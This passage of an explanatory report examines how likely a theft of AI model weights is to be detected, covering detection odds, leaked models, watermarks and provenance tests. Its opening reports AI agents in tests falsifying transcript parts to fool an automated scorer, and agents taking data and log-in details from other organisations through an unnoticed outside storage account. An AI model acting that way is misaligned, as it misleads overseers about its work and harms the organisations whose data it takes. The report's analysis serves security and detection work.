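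Developers can't count on having as good a record of a theft by a human intruder, who leaves no transcript of commands like the one an AI agent produces in a test. Even transcripts aren't entirely reliable. In roughly 7% of those they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small parts that agents had falsified. The falsifications were aimed at the test's automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign of attempts to deceive people.

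The main reason to worry about weights is that data had a way out of the research systems that went unnoticed for about 11 days. The agents used the account on an outside storage service to hold data and log-in details from July 9 to July 13, and OpenAI identified that account only on about July 20. At a steady 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about 9 days to copy. But nobody has said how much data the route could carry, or whether a terabyte leaving through it would have set off an alarm that smaller files did not.

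These incidents differ from a theft of weights in ways that limit the comparison. The agents took things from other organisations, and were mostly looking for how a test was scored. The files were small. One private file was 731 megabytes, and a terabyte is nearly 1,400 times as large. That file travelled towards OpenAI, so a limit on outgoing data would have had little effect on it. OpenAI was also running the tests in a research environment with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and a developer may watch the servers that hold its best models more closely.

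So neither 9 days nor 54 is a usable estimate of how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed. A skilled spy would be far quieter than 700 agents and leave fewer records, but would also have to move much more data. The incidents are better evidence about one company's habits. They show that in mid-2026 a leading developer could overlook unauthorised connections from its own network for weeks, even though it had the records that would reveal them.

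### What silence proves

If no developer has reported that an intruder copied a frontier model's weights, that is some evidence that no such theft has happened. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a theft is to become known.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 have had their weights stolen. If half of the thefts become known, 90 developers have no reported theft, but 10 of them (11%) have been robbed. If only a tenth of the thefts become known, 98 developers have no reported theft, but 18 of them (18%) have been robbed.

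In general, let π be the probability of a theft before anyone considers the silence, and k the probability that a theft would have become known by now. Then:

chance of a theft, given silence = π(1 − k) ÷ (1 − πk)

The 20% is invented, as are the other starting values in this table.

| Starting chance of a theft | If 10% of thefts become known | If 50% become known | If 90% become known |
|---|---|---|---|
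| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

The lack of a reported theft should hardly reassure someone who starts with a 50% estimate of the chance of a theft and thinks that few thefts come to light. It also gives someone who starts at 5% little reason to worry more, because it can never raise the estimate. Two people who disagree about the starting chance will still disagree unless k is high.

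For a thief as hard to find as the average espionage intruder, k may be low. In the earlier example of a 10-day copy, the developer had about a 10% chance of noticing anything before its 90-day logs expired. That matches the left-hand column, which assumes that the developer would tell everyone. The forum case suggests that it might not. If developers notice 30% of thefts and announce half of those, the public learns of only 15%. From a starting chance of 20%, a developer that has noticed nothing should put the chance that it has been robbed at 15%, and an outsider who has heard nothing should put it at 18%.

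The longer a possible theft goes undiscovered, the less likely it is to have happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model was stolen, and that a theft would have a 20% chance of being discovered each year. The chance that the model was stolen then falls to 17% after one year without discovery and to 8% after five. But the yearly chance of discovery probably declines, because after a few years the thief may have stopped using the outdated model and the logs will be gone.

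The absence of a reported theft is stronger evidence that none happened if the developer has searched for one. Until August 2026, the lack of any report about the Medicare portal was almost worthless as evidence, because neither side had looked. If a search of old records has a 70% chance of revealing a theft and finds nothing, an estimated 20% chance that a theft occurred falls to 7%. The search has to cover the period and the machines that a thief would have used, and if the developer publishes only the result, outsiders cannot judge whether the 70% is realistic.

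### Copies that turn up in public

A theft comes to light most quickly when somebody publishes the weights. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 somebody uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model.

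Both models were leaked by people who had received them legitimately, so neither case involved an undetected intruder in the developer's network. Both leaks came to light within days because the leakers wanted others to have the files. A state that steals a model for its own use does not want others to have it. Estimating the number of thefts from published leaks would therefore miss such cases, just as counting only discovered intrusions misses the undiscovered ones.

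### Marks hidden in the weights

According to Mensch, the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark with which the owner could identify where and when a thief had taken a copy. They hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a small model by very slightly changing many randomly chosen weights. The message contains the exact time and the copy's data centre or server, and an error-correcting code repairs a limited number of misread bits. Adding the watermark takes about a tenth of a second on one AI chip.

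A thief will probably train the stolen model further, which changes the weights. The researchers continued training the marked model on 1.2 million tokens and could still read the message without error. They did not test whether a thief who knows about the mark can remove it.

Their watermark test was also milder than their compression experiments, in which they repaired the shrunken model by training it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A thief who compressed a stolen model the same way would discard much of the fine detail in the weights before training began. The watermark might survive because it is spread over many weights, but the fine-tuning experiment doesn't show that it would.

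The owner must also have marked each server's copy with a different message before the theft. To read the message, the owner must get hold of the stolen file, because answers from a chatbot aren't enough.

### Testing whether two models share an origin

If a model has no watermark, its owner can still compare it with a suspicious model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that training begins with random numbers. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to have matching hidden units, the small components that make up each layer, in the same positions, but a model derived from another usually keeps them there.

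In the simplest version of the test, the examiner measures how closely the two models match, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again. The examiner repeats the shuffle 999 times to see how close a match chance alone can produce. If the models are unrelated, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the original order will match better than all 999 shuffles. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 openly available models and correctly identified every related pair.

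A thief can defeat the simple version by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues devised another test that first matches up units that behave alike. It still worked after such changes, and even after individual layers were retrained, but unlike the simple version it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

The evidence is weaker if the owner can only put questions to the suspicious model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared answers from more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. They found 80% to 90% of the models derived from the one in question, and 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derived from it.

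Those rates would produce mostly false alarms in a search for one stolen model. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services, one of which runs the stolen copy, with a test that catches 85% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. The owner should expect about 10 false alarms, so each alarm has only about an 8% chance of pointing to the stolen copy. A rival's model may also give similar answers because the rival trained it on answers from the owner's service, without ever having access to the weights.

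A single similarity score is hard to interpret, as a dispute in July 2025 showed. An anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Pangu Pro, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It measured how widely the weights vary in each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. The group took this as evidence that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei's AI laboratory denied that it had developed Pangu by further training another company's model. Defenders of Pangu replied that other pairs of models also score highly on this measure.

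That objection is strong. Layers at the same depth may do similar work in any two models, so a high correlation such as 0.927 means little until someone shows how high unrelated models score. The shuffling test supplies a comparison of that kind. Alibaba had also published the weights of Qwen 2.5 for others to use, so proving a shared origin wouldn't have proved theft.

### If the thief keeps the model private

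Most of these methods depend on the thief letting somebody else see the model or use it.

| Route | What it requires | Can it work if the thief runs the model privately? |
|---|---|---|
| Published copy | Somebody releases the weights | No |
| Forensic watermark | The owner gets the stolen file | No |
| Comparison of weights | The owner gets the stolen file | No |
| Comparison of answers | The owner can question the model | No |
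| Search of old logs | The logs survive and somebody reads them | Yes |
| Intelligence on the thief | An agency can observe the thief | Yes |

A thief can run a stolen model on an isolated network and give its answers only to trusted staff. An intelligence agency might still learn of the theft from an informant or by breaking into that network, as Dutch intelligence reportedly did with Cozy Bear. If the agency obtained a copy of the model, the owner could check it for a watermark or compare its weights with those of the original.

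A thief who wants to start a business has a harder time keeping the theft secret than a state-run laboratory, which doesn't need to raise money from investors. Ding needed investors and told them he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice. Google reviewed his past activity after it heard about his company.

### A copy doesn't name the thief

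A developer that recognises a stolen copy of its model knows that a theft happened, and a watermark may also show when the copy was taken and from which server. Investigators can then check who had access to that server at that time, if the logs still exist. If the copy is found two years after the theft and the developer keeps logs for only one year, the developer may learn the date of the theft but will have no access records from it.

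The person who has a copy of a model's weights may not be the one who stole them. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it, and a spy agency could pass it to a company that doesn't know where it came from. Tests of whether two models share an origin can't show how someone got the weights, since they give the same result for a thief, a buyer and somebody who downloaded a leak.

Each step lowers the chance of naming the thief. With invented figures, if a stolen model has a 20% chance of surfacing, its owner an 80% chance of recognising it and investigators a 25% chance of tracing it to the thief, the chance of attribution by this route is 4%. Mistral did better because it had given its model to only a few customers, so it had few suspects. If an unnoticed intruder copies a model from a developer's own servers, the developer may have no suspects.
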